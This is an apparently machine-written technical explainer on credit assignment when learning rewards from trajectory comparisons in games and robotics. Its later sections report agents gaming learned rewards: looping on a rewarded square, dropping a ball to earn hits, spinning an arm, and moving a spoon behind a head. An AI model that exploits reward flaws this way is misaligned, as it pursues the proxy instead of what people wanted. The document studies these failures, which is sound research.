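# Credit assignment from trajectory-level preferences in long-horizon embodied tasks

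## How preference training differs between a chatbot and a game agent

Preference training teaches a machine learning system from comparisons. A judge, usually a person, picks the better of two examples of the system's behaviour, and a training algorithm makes similar behaviour more likely. The method suits goals that people recognise easily but struggle to write as a formula, such as a helpful answer or a natural-looking walk. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network learns to predict the judge's choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many early applications were control problems, and that the method became famous only with the release of ChatGPT.

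Chatbots and game agents go through much the same stages of training. A chatbot writes a text, and someone judges it. A game agent or robot, by contrast, takes hundreds or thousands of small actions in a world that reacts to each one, and someone then judges part of that sequence. The training algorithm then has to estimate which actions led to that judgment, a problem researchers call credit assignment.

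### One response, from prompt to update

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. The team started from GPT-3, a model that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in internet text. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on these.

Suppose a prompt asks for a short story about a bear at the beach. The model writes two stories, and a contractor reads both and prefers the second. (In practice, each contractor ranked four to nine responses at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.) A reward model, a network trained on such judgements to score behaviour, takes the prompt and one complete story as input and outputs a single number. Its training pushes the preferred story's number above the other's.

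In the last stage, which needs no contractor, the language model answers a new prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A small penalty at every token keeps the language model close to where it started, because a model that drifts too far starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Ouyang and colleagues call the chatbot setting "a bandit environment". It presents a random customer prompt, receives a response, returns a reward and ends the episode. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, where the player makes one choice and collects one reward, with no later states to reach. On this view credit assignment is barely a problem, because the whole response counts as one action and receives the whole score.

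That is a simplification, because the model chooses a response one token at a time. *From r to Q* (2024) treats each token as an action and all the tokens so far as the state. It therefore makes sense to ask which of 300 tokens made the story better, and *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) argues for rewards on single tokens for this reason. The problem is still less severe than it is for a robot. The text before token 200 fully determines the state the model faced there, because each transition only appends the chosen token, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes. Both stories also start from the same state, since they answer the same prompt. Another practical benefit, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), is that the model never has to explore how its environment works.

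This does not hold for every language model. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes ordinary preference training as a decision process of length one, and contrasts it with training models that browse, call tools and act over many steps with a partial view of their surroundings. Such models have much the same credit assignment problem as a game agent, and the problem is easy by comparison for a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt.

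### The same stages in a game

*Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) applies these stages to an agent for the console game *Bleeding Edge*, treating the agent's first observation as the prompt. The counterpart of learning to predict text is behavioural cloning, in which a policy learns from recorded human play to predict which buttons the player pressed, given what the player saw. Cloning alone taught ByteDance's game agent in *Lumine* (2025) its basic skills, using 1,731 hours of recordings. After cloning, the *Bleeding Edge* agent plays the game, a judge compares two recordings of its play, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and the agent's policy changes to earn more predicted reward.

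When a chatbot emits a token, that token is added to the text, whereas the result of a game agent pushing the stick forward depends on the slope, the physics engine and any other characters nearby. Some simulators are fully deterministic, but the agent still has to learn what its actions do by trying them.

The agent also sees only part of the game state. The screen shows what the camera faces, so it does not show an opponent behind the character. Designers compensate by giving the agent recent history; the *Lumine* agent keeps up to 20 recent steps in context. A judge who watches a clip cannot recover the full game state either, whereas a judge who reads a text has all of it.

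One clip may also look better than another because it began in a better place. In *Bleeding Edge*, a player appears at one of four places, and a clip cut from the middle of a match begins wherever earlier actions left the character.

Small errors matter more for a game agent than for a chatbot. An agent that turns a few degrees too far faces a wall that the human players in its training data never faced. It has little evidence for choosing its next action, which may carry it further from anything it has seen. A chatbot's mistakes can also lead to more mistakes, but through the text it has written. The game agent's mistake changes which places, objects and opponents it will meet for the rest of the episode, so an action two seconds in can determine how its behavior at ten seconds is judged.

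Finally, game agents act over long sequences. At 10 decisions a second, a ten-second task takes 100 steps, where a step is one observation and one action, and a five-minute task takes 3,000. The *Lumine* agent issues keyboard and mouse actions 30 times a second and completes a five-hour storyline, which comes to 540,000 actions. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, however long the clips are. A 300-token chatbot response has as many decisions as 30 seconds of play at 10 decisions a second, so length alone does not separate the two fields. The game combines long sequences with an uncertain world, a partial view and unequal starting points.

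### The vocabulary of sequential decisions

Reinforcement learning describes all of this with a few terms. At step $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$. The agent takes an action $a_t$, which it draws from its policy $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, the function that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The world then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. A trajectory $\tau$ is the full sequence of steps in one episode, and Lambert writes its probability as a product with two factors for every step, one for the agent's choice and one for the world's reaction:

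$$P(\tau) = \rho_0(s_0)\cdot \big[\pi(a_0 \mid s_0)\, p(s_1 \mid s_0, a_0)\big]\cdot \big[\pi(a_1 \mid s_1)\, p(s_2 \mid s_1, a_1)\big]\cdots$$

Here $\rho_0$ is the distribution of starting states, and the dots stand for the remaining steps of the episode. For a chatbot, every factor $p$ equals one and both responses share the same $s_0$, so any difference between them comes from the policy. For a game agent, differences also come from the starting state and the environment, and the agent determines only the factors $\pi$.

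The return is the sum of rewards over all or part of a trajectory. Later rewards usually count for less, because a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37 per cent of its weight, and a reward 3,000 steps away keeps practically none. Language-model training normally doesn't discount rewards ($\gamma = 1$).

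The value of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the return that the policy can expect from that state onwards. Write $Q^\pi(s,a)$ for the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows its policy as usual. The advantage of the action is the difference:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

An action's advantage measures how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour from the same state. If a robot is two strides from the door it has to reach, its state has a high value, however it got there. Another stride towards the door has an advantage near zero if the policy nearly always takes that stride, while a turn away from the door has a negative advantage. A judge who watches a short clip sees both how good the robot's position is and how good its action is.

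### Clips, and the loss that scores them

All these quantities require a reward at each step, but in preference training nobody provides one. Christiano et al. (2017) established the usual solution in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They asked people to compare segments (continuous parts of a trajectory) and used the comparisons to fit a network $\hat r$ that assigns a reward to every step.

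Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had simulated judges compare segments in 2012, and assumed that the system could return to any chosen state. Christiano and colleagues, who say they closely followed this work, dropped that assumption, so their segments generally began from different states. They also used human judges and deep networks.

The link between step rewards and verdicts is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. For two segments $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, the predicted probability that the judge prefers the first is

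$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$, which stands in for the state. Dividing through shows that the probability is a sigmoid of the difference between the two sums. Equal totals give 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 3 gives 95. Training then minimises

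$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{i\in\mathcal D} \Big(z_i\log \hat P_i + (1-z_i)\log\big(1-\hat P_i\big)\Big)$$

over the database $\mathcal D$ of comparisons. For pair $i$, $\hat P_i$ is the predicted probability that the judge prefers the first segment. The label $z_i$ is 1 if the judge chose that segment, 0 if the judge chose the other, and ½ for a tie. Pairs that the judge could not compare stay out of the database. For a chatbot each sum shrinks to the one score of the whole response, and the formula is otherwise the same.

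*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions about judges that leads to the Bradley-Terry model: every item has a fixed true score, each judge adds a personal bias, and the difference between a judge's two biases follows a logistic distribution. The model does not account for carelessness, since a distracted judge errs even when one clip is far better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 per cent chance that the judge answers at random. The formula also applies no discounting inside a segment, so it assumes the judge does not care when something good happens. Because the loss depends only on the summed rewards, it does not determine how a total is divided among the steps.

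The clips lasted 1.5 seconds in the simulated robot tasks (15 to 60 steps, depending on the task) and about 1.7 seconds in Atari games (25 steps). With very short clips, people spent most of their effort working out what was going on, but beyond a certain length, judging time grew in proportion to clip length. To make good use of people's time, Christiano and colleagues aimed for the shortest clips past that point. Longer clips were more helpful individually but less helpful per frame.

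With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. It also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Atari games were harder, though with 5,500 human comparisons the agent learned most of the seven to some degree. It never got past the first level of *Q\*bert*, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

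A 25-step clip makes the credit assignment problem smaller because the judge's preference can only apply to those 25 steps, but the judge cannot see what the steps led to. Clips may also start from unequal positions, so Christiano and colleagues told their Atari judges to ignore how the agent had got into its situation and consider only what happened in the clip. It is doubtful that people can do this, because much of what a clip shows is the position the agent started from.

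They also found that they had to keep collecting comparisons while the policy learned. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, an agent playing *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies. The improving policy had reached situations that the early comparisons did not cover.

### The test beds

Human judges are slow, so Christiano and colleagues ran many of their experiments with scripted preferences, labels computed from a known rule or reward. Their script preferred whichever clip had the higher true reward. Much of the later research also uses scripted preferences, in simulators where the true reward can both produce the labels and grade the trained agent. These labels contain no errors from misreading a clip, and they follow the assumed rule far more closely than a person's would.

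Three test beds recur in this research. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta-World as 50 manipulation tasks for one simulated robot arm, such as closing a drawer or picking up an object and placing it at a target. In MuJoCo locomotion, named after a physics simulator, simple simulated bodies, including a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker, must move forward without falling over. AntMaze puts a four-legged robot in a maze and, according to *GoldenStart* (2026), rewards it only when it reaches the goal.

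AntMaze comes from *D4RL* (2020), a collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns only from recorded data. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) still calls D4RL the default benchmark for that setting. An AntMaze episode can run to 700 steps in the smallest maze and 1,000 in the larger ones, according to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025). A 25-step segment from the middle of an episode usually shows a robot walking down a corridor with the goal out of view.

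## What a comparison does and does not say about single steps

Suppose a game agent has to open a door, and judges compare two clips of five steps each. In one clip the agent takes two steps towards a switch, presses it, and stands still for two steps while the door slides open. In the other it wanders around the room. A reward model gives the first clip a return of 2 and the second a return of 0, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that a judge prefers the first with probability

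$$\sigma(2-0)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2}}\approx 0.88$$

If 88 per cent of judges do prefer it, the reward model fits this pair as well as any model can. Since only the totals count, any five numbers that add up to 2 fit the winning clip equally well. Here are three sets:

| Step in the winning clip | Decisive step only | Even credit | Costly approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk towards the switch | 0 | 0.4 | −1 |
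| Walk towards the switch | 0 | 0.4 | −1 |
| Press the switch | 2 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Stand by the opening door | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Stand by the opening door | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Return | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose an agent is trained on each set, with a reward of 0 for every other kind of step and a switch that works only once. With all the credit on the decisive step, the agent learns to walk to the switch from anywhere and press it. With even credit, it also learns to press the switch, but mainly because it then receives 0.4 for each step it stands by the door. Those rewards add up to almost 39 in a 100-step episode, so the agent has a good reason never to walk through the open door.

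When each step toward the switch loses the agent one point, an agent that starts two steps away presses the switch, since it loses 2 points and gains 4. If it starts five steps away, it would lose more points walking than it would gain from the press, so it stays where it is. Even from two steps away, an agent that is still learning and manages to press the switch on fewer than half its approaches loses points on average, and may learn to keep away.

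In practice the data provide even less information than this, because most pairs get one label rather than labels from a panel of judges. With one label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the returns grows (0.13 at a gap of 2, 0.02 at a gap of 4), so only other comparisons or a penalty on large rewards can fix the gap at 2. Most methods built on the Bradley-Terry model do not address credit assignment within a trajectory, according to *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about single-step rewards, and trains its reward model to predict the judge's reasons as well as the choice.

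### The free constant

Adding the same constant $c$ to the reward of every step changes none of these comparisons. Each clip of $k$ steps gains $ck$, which cancels in the difference:

$$\Big(\sum_t \hat r^1_t + ck\Big) - \Big(\sum_t \hat r^2_t + ck\Big) = \sum_t \hat r^1_t - \sum_t \hat r^2_t$$

The agent maximises its return over whole episodes, and adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step adds $cT$ to the return of a $T$-step episode. This is harmless if all episodes have the same length. If the agent's behaviour affects when the episode ends, a positive $c$ gives it an incentive to stay alive and a negative $c$ gives it an incentive to finish early. With $c = 0.1$, a thousand extra steps add 100 to the return, far more than the 2 points for opening the door. Discounting at $\gamma = 0.99$ cuts the 100 to about 10, which is still five times the reward for opening the door.

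In *Parenting*, Frye and Feige (2019) describe a small grid world where a movable box stands between an agent and its goal. Their reward model gives 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for pushing the box into a corner it can never leave, and 0 otherwise. The safe route takes seven steps and scores 1, while the shortcut takes five steps and scores 0. Subtracting 1 from the reward at every step changes these scores to −6 and −5, so the agent now takes the shortcut and traps the box. Comparisons of equal-length clips cannot distinguish the two reward models.

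Every working system has to pick some value for $c$. Christiano and colleagues shifted their predicted rewards to an average of zero, noting that the data don't determine where the rewards should be centred, and they made all episodes the same length. Other teams squash the network's outputs into a fixed range or penalise large weights. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) criticise the papers using these fixes for never discussing their assumptions about what the judge wants. An average of zero, for instance, rewards an agent for prolonging any episode going better than average, whether or not the judge wants it to last longer.

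Comparing clips of unequal length gives some evidence about $c$. If one clip has five steps and the other three, the constant changes the difference between their returns by $2c$. If the two clips are equally good and judges split evenly, a reward model with a stray $c$ of 0.1 predicts a 55 per cent preference for the longer clip, and the mismatch raises its loss. The evidence is weak, though, because it takes about 400 labels for a gap of five percentage points to equal two standard errors.

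Knox and colleagues tested this with people recruited online, who compared three-step segments from a delivery game on a grid. Some segments reached the end of the game early, and the researchers filled the remaining steps with dummies whose reward they fixed at 0. Without the early-ending segments, a policy trained with the standard summed-reward model scored −12.7, where 1 is optimal play and 0 is random play. With them, policies trained with the same model played near-optimally, even from a fifth or a tenth of the 1,812 comparisons. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes a similar fix, which adds 50 artificially labelled pairs to each set of human preferences.

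The patch assumes that judges value the time after an episode at zero. Knox and colleagues doubt that this always holds, since a robot that finishes early may be free to do something else useful. The patch also doesn't remove the problem completely. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) found that learned rewards often still carry an arbitrary bias towards ending the episode or avoiding the end. The bias depends on loops, which are paths that return to the state they started from. If any loop has a positive total reward, an undiscounted agent can circle it forever, and if every loop has a negative total, the agent does best to finish. In 1,080 runs on small grid worlds with scripted labels, the researchers compared an agent that maximised the sum of the learned scores with one that took the highest-scoring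 action at each step. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and the loop rule correctly predicted which did better in 73 of them.

### Comparisons as equations

Many different sets of step rewards could explain a single comparison, but the same situations recur across clips, and each recurrence narrows the possibilities. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, study an agent that receives one total score per episode. They model that score as a sum over state-action pairs, where each pair's unknown reward is multiplied by the number of times the pair occurs in the episode. One total is not enough to recover the individual rewards, but totals from many episodes form a system of linear equations, which least squares can solve approximately.

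Comparisons work in the same way, except that the equations contain differences between visit counts. Take three kinds of step: walking, with reward $w$, pressing the switch, with reward $p$, and bumping into a wall, with reward $b$. Suppose a large panel of judges gives these results:

- A clip with one press, one bump and three walking steps beats five walking steps 73 per cent of the time. The difference in returns is then 1, so $p + b - 2w = 1$.
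- A clip with one press and four walking steps beats one with a bump and four walking steps 95 per cent of the time, so $p - b = 3$.

Together these give $p = w + 2$ and $b = w - 1$, where $w$ is again the free constant. If the judges are also indifferent between five walking steps and three, then $2w = 0$. This determines all three rewards without any judge scoring a single step: 0 for walking, 2 for pressing and $-1$ for bumping.

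Now suppose the door's opening counts as a separate step with reward $o$, and every clip shows either both the press and the opening or neither. The two rewards then appear in the equations only as the sum $p + o$. The data can establish that $p + o = 2$, but the values $(2, 0)$, $(0, 2)$ and $(5, -3)$ for $(p, o)$ all fit equally well. More comparisons of the same kind would not help. A clip with a press and a jammed door would help, as would a clip that ends between the press and the opening, although a judge who sees a press with no result may not know how to judge it.

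The ambiguity does no harm if pressing and opening always occur together in the game, since no behaviour can earn one reward without the other. But if they occur together only in the recordings, an agent that has learned $p = 5$ and $o = -3$ will press a switch that opens nothing. The same ambiguity can give credit to cues that merely accompany success, a problem that *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) examines.

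A robot that observes continuous joint positions or camera images almost never encounters exactly the same state twice. The 700 comparisons in Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks covered between 21,000 and 84,000 steps, if no clips overlapped. If each step's reward is treated as a separate unknown and each comparison supplies one equation, there are at least 30 unknowns per equation.

### What unlimited data would settle

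*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) examines how far unlimited comparisons would determine the reward if the judges followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If the judges compare fragments of every length, including a single step against an empty fragment, the data determine the reward of every step that can occur. If they compare only whole trajectories from the usual starting states, steps that the agent can never reach may have any reward, and the rewards of the other steps are determined only up to potential shaping.

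Potential shaping gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Moving to a state with a higher number adds reward, and moving back subtracts about as much, so the agent can't gain by going round in circles. This kind of change never alters which policies are best. The penalty for approaching the switch would be harmless if it were part of a complete shaping scheme, in which walking away restored the reward that walking closer had removed, but one pair of clips can't establish that it is.

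Finding the best policy does not require a unique set of single-step rewards. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that, because the sigmoid is invertible, exact choice probabilities determine the difference between any two returns, and these differences determine the optimal policy as long as the judge sees the full state. Training from clips falls well short of these conditions because the clips usually have one fixed length, the labels are few, and the judge sees only part of the state.

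The theory also requires judges to err more often when two clips are closer in value. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a pair that splits judges 55 to 45 is closer than one that splits them 95 to 5, so the error rate shows how much better one clip is. If a judge never errs, the labels reveal only the order. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize or losing 10. A judge who never errs ranks the prize first, safety second and the loss last, whether the prize is worth 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10. Many scripted judges never err, including the one in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, so in this respect their labels are less informative than a person's.

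### Dueling Posterior Sampling

In *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) built a learning algorithm on these equations and proved what they believe is the first performance guarantee for reinforcement learning from preferences. The algorithm tracks which rewards remain plausible and uses the remaining uncertainty to choose what to try next.

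For comparison $i$, let $x_i$ be the visit counts of the second trajectory minus those of the first, and let $y_i$ be $+\tfrac12$ if the judge prefers the second and $-\tfrac12$ otherwise. The estimated rewards are

$$\hat r = M^{-1}\sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$$

This is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty (of strength $\lambda$) on large rewards. The algorithm places a Gaussian distribution around the estimate, with covariance proportional to $M^{-1}$. The distribution is narrow for combinations of rewards that many comparisons have tested and stays wide for untested ones. In the door example, the distribution for $p + o$ would narrow with each comparison, while the distribution for $p - o$ would stay wide.

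In each round the algorithm draws two sets of rewards from this distribution, along with two guesses at how the world responds to actions. It computes the best policy for each draw, runs both policies, and asks the judge which trajectory was better. When the credit for some event is still in doubt, the two draws often give it different rewards, and the policies then behave differently. The next comparison therefore tends to supply a missing equation, which a fixed set of recordings cannot do.

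The guarantee concerns regret, here the total reward the agent loses during learning by not following the best policy from the start. With high probability, the expected regret after $T$ steps eventually grows no faster than

$$S\sqrt{2AT\log A}$$

where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. The square root means that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes finite lists of states and actions, episodes of fixed length, and bounded rewards that add up over a trajectory. It also replaces the sigmoid with a straight line, so that the probability of a preference rises in proportion to the difference in returns. And the result is asymptotic, which means it doesn't say how many comparisons a given task needs.

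Novoseller and colleagues also state that the sampled rewards converge to the true ones. With episodes of fixed length, this can hold only up to the free constant $c$, because the entries of $x_i$ sum to zero and so no comparison gives information about $c$. The best policy is unaffected, since $c$ adds the same amount to every episode.

They tested the method on three small simulated problems with noisy scripted judges. The largest was Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine must rock its way out of a valley. They divided the car's positions and speeds into 100 cells, gave it three possible actions at each step, and ran each episode for up to 500 steps. The method clearly beat an earlier preference-based algorithm and was competitive with one that received the true reward at every step. It worked on Mountain Car even though the proof assumes episodes of equal length and those episodes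 vary. This is less surprising given that the judge compared whole episodes of unequal length, since such comparisons carry information about $c$.

Later theory relaxes some of the assumptions. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, use the sigmoid, prove bounds that hold after any finite number of rounds, and allow trajectory scores that don't break down into step rewards. Their method requires a known list of features describing each trajectory. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under the Bradley-Terry model, learning from comparisons needs about as much data as learning from a numerical score for each trajectory, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

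### Why a neural network still returns one answer

A neural network trained on clips has no explicit record of what remains undecided. It outputs one number for every step, including steps on which the data are silent. To see where the number comes from, take a pair in which the first clip wins, and ask how the loss changes with the reward of one step:

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial \hat r^1_t} = -(1-\hat P), \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial \hat r^2_t} = 1-\hat P$$

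Here $\hat P$ is the predicted probability that the first clip wins. The right-hand sides do not depend on $t$, so training pushes the reward of every step in the winning clip up by the same amount and the reward of every step in the losing clip down by that amount. If the rewards were ten separate numbers that started at zero, training until the clips' total rewards differed by 2 would leave 0.2 on each winning step and −0.2 on each losing step. Adding 0.2 to every reward gives the even-credit column of the table. Training therefore spreads credit evenly by default, and only the links between clips can improve on that.

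A reward network links similar steps in different clips through its smoothness, the tendency to give similar inputs similar outputs. Ordinary walking looks much the same in winning and losing clips, so over many comparisons the upward and downward changes to its reward roughly cancel. Pressing the switch occurs mostly in winning clips, so its reward rises. The model can therefore identify the decisive step without anyone labeling it. But smoothness also spreads credit to steps that merely look similar, such as the frame before the press, which is almost identical to the press at ten decisions a second.

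When several ways of dividing the credit fit the data equally well, the starting weights and the regularisation (any pressure towards simpler solutions) determine which one the model learns. Training begins from random weights and tends to settle on a nearby solution that fits, so a different random start can divide the credit differently. In the door example, a penalty on squared rewards would split the credit equally even if the judges cared only about the open door, because $1^2 + 1^2$ is less than $2^2 + 0^2$.

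Christiano and colleagues penalised large weights, used dropout in some domains, and averaged the outputs of several networks, each trained on a different resampling of the comparisons. These measures guard against overfitting, and averaging also reduces some of the random variation from training. But networks with the same design share the same biases, so they can all divide credit wrongly in the same way. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes a more cautious approach, which is to make a choice that is robust across all the rewards that fit the data.

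A good score on held-out comparisons is little reassurance, because those comparisons usually come from the same kinds of clip and contain the same ties. The rewards matter most once the agent improves and reaches states that no judge has seen. Skalse and colleagues point out that when a learned reward is used in an environment with very different reachable states, its values there depend mostly on the learning algorithm's biases. Fixing one known error may not help either. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which deals with language models, argues that trying to remove a bias from a reward model can shift it onto a correlated feature, and that an audit may not be able to tell this from success.

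## How misplaced credit shows in a trained agent

A reward model's mistakes start to matter when an agent trains on its scores. Training makes the agent repeat whichever steps score highest, whether or not they deserve the reward. If the model overrates a step that was rare in the recordings, that step can therefore become most of what the agent does.

### From wrong rewards to wrong behaviour

Repetition is the easiest sign to spot. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, describe an agent in a small grid world that has to water every tomato plant. The true reward counts only the first visit to each plant. The reward model was trained on 1,800 comparisons of whole episodes, with simulated labels. In many of the pairs, the preferred episode had more visits to tomato squares, so the model gave a positive reward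 for every entry to one. The agent then went to one tomato square and stayed there.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a small amount of misplaced reward can keep an agent from its goal. The agent waits in a common state, passes through an intermediate state that gives −1 point, reaches a valuable goal, and returns to waiting. Suppose the goal gives 20 points and the wait lasts 30 steps on average. A full cycle then takes 32 steps and yields 19 points, or about 0.59 per step. If the learned reward gives the intermediate state +1 instead of −1, the cycle yields 21 points, or about 0.66 per step, but staying in the intermediate state yields 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there permanently and loses 1 point per step under the true reward, the worst possible result.

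The trap requires a goal that the agent can't revisit often and a stepping stone where it can stay indefinitely. Many games have both. Marklund and colleagues point to two Atari agents from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent stayed indefinitely on the top rung of a ladder that leads towards a key. In *Private Eye*, the agent paced left and right under a window instead of jumping up to catch the suspect.

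Misplaced negative reward keeps an agent from taking a step it needs. In an invented example, an agent in a platform game must jump a gap to reach the exit. Early in training, nine jumps in ten end in a fall, so judges usually prefer the clip in which the agent stays on the ledge. Because the jump and the fall occur together in the rejected clips, the reward model may give low reward to both. The agent then stops jumping, so no later clip shows a successful jump. Something similar happened in Ibarz and colleagues' experiments with *Montezuma's Revenge*. The human judges penalized deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. This isn't a pure case of misplaced credit, since the judges did dislike the deaths.

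An agent can also learn to do things that usually accompany success without succeeding. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, the same judges favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so it was sometimes worth it for the agent to drop the ball and get an easy hit after the restart. *CriticHack* (2026) measures a comparable effect on a robot drawer task. Training on Robometer, a learned visual reward model, raised the success rate, but the robot also failed more often by opening a distractor instead. Such failures were 9.2 percentage points more common than after training on the true reward with the same task, layout and optimiser.

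Finally, the agent may reach states that no comparison covered. In a hypothetical racing game, every clip might show a car on the road, where faster is usually better, so the clips don't determine the reward for driving fast across the infield. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) reports this failure in a grid world with two rooms, where the true reward is for staying in the inner one. The agent that supplied the clips mostly stayed inside, and single reward networks gave spuriously high rewards to some squares outside. Some new agents trained on these rewards ended with a true return near zero. When trained on the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original.

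Robot training data has the same kind of gap. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam and M. (2026) note that successful behaviour dominates the large robot datasets and that failures on real hardware are expensive to collect.

### Experiments on causal confusion

Causal confusion occurs when a model relies on a feature that merely accompanies the real cause of a verdict. The standard study of it in this field, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), used three simulated robot tasks: moving an arm's tip to a target (Reacher), bringing a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. Tien and colleagues recorded an expert policy with varying amounts of random action mixed in, and a script labelled 52,326 pairs of trajectories by the true reward. Since 324 trajectories form exactly that many pairs, the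 behaviour was probably much less varied than the number of labels suggests.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The Reacher arm folded up and spun. High joint speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the recordings, and the reward model learned this correlation. Suppose, for illustration, that the model adds 0.01 per unit of speed and recorded speeds stay below 5. Speed then adds less than 0.05 per step, too little to change many of the model's predicted preferences. But an agent that spins at a speed of 200 gets 2 per step from speed, which may be more than it could get by reaching the target.

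In nearly all recordings of the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward a smaller signed distance, so a spoon behind the head, where the distance is negative, scored better than a spoon at the mouth. Removing irrelevant inputs helped a great deal with Reacher but not with feeding, because the feeding error involves a feature that matters to the task.

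When Tien and colleagues removed the food particles from the reward model's input, success at feeding fell from 97 to 4 per cent. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99 per cent of the time without the particles in its input, so the missing information harmed reward assignment rather than the robot's ability to act. Itch scratching failed even with more data, a larger network and error-free labels, but improved sharply once the reward model received a ready-made signal that a scratch had occurred.

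In a more recent experiment, reported in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) created the confusion on purpose. They gave a simulated robot two cubes and the task of handling the larger one. The larger cube was red in all 1,000 scripted comparisons for the picking task, and they swapped the colours for testing. A standard Bradley-Terry reward model's accuracy fell from 98 to 54 per cent with numerical state readings as input, and from 83 to 17 per cent with camera images, which means the image-based model usually preferred the wrong cube. Baselines trained on several tasks at once gained little from more comparisons, up to 2,000 per task, because every extra pair contained the same coincidence.

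Models did not always rely on the shortcut. On a pushing task, the state-based model kept 99 per cent accuracy after the swap. The 2022 experiments are better evidence about ordinary practice because nobody planted a misleading cue in those recordings.

### Repairing a reward with trajectory comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start from a reward function that a person has written and use comparisons to correct it. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, adds a learned correction $g$ at each step:

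$$\hat r(s,a,s') = \hat r_{\text{written}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

In each round the agent trains on the current reward, and a judge compares its trajectories with those of a fixed reference policy, which need not be good. The usual preference loss then fits the correction $g$, with two added penalties. One keeps the correction near zero for both trajectories when the written reward already ranks the pair correctly. The other applies when the written reward ranks the pair wrongly, and keeps the correction near zero only for the winner, so that the correction mostly lowers the loser's reward. This assumes that written rewards usually go wrong by being too generous somewhere. However, both penalties act on the correction's total over a trajectory, so they do not determine which of the loser's steps should lose reward.

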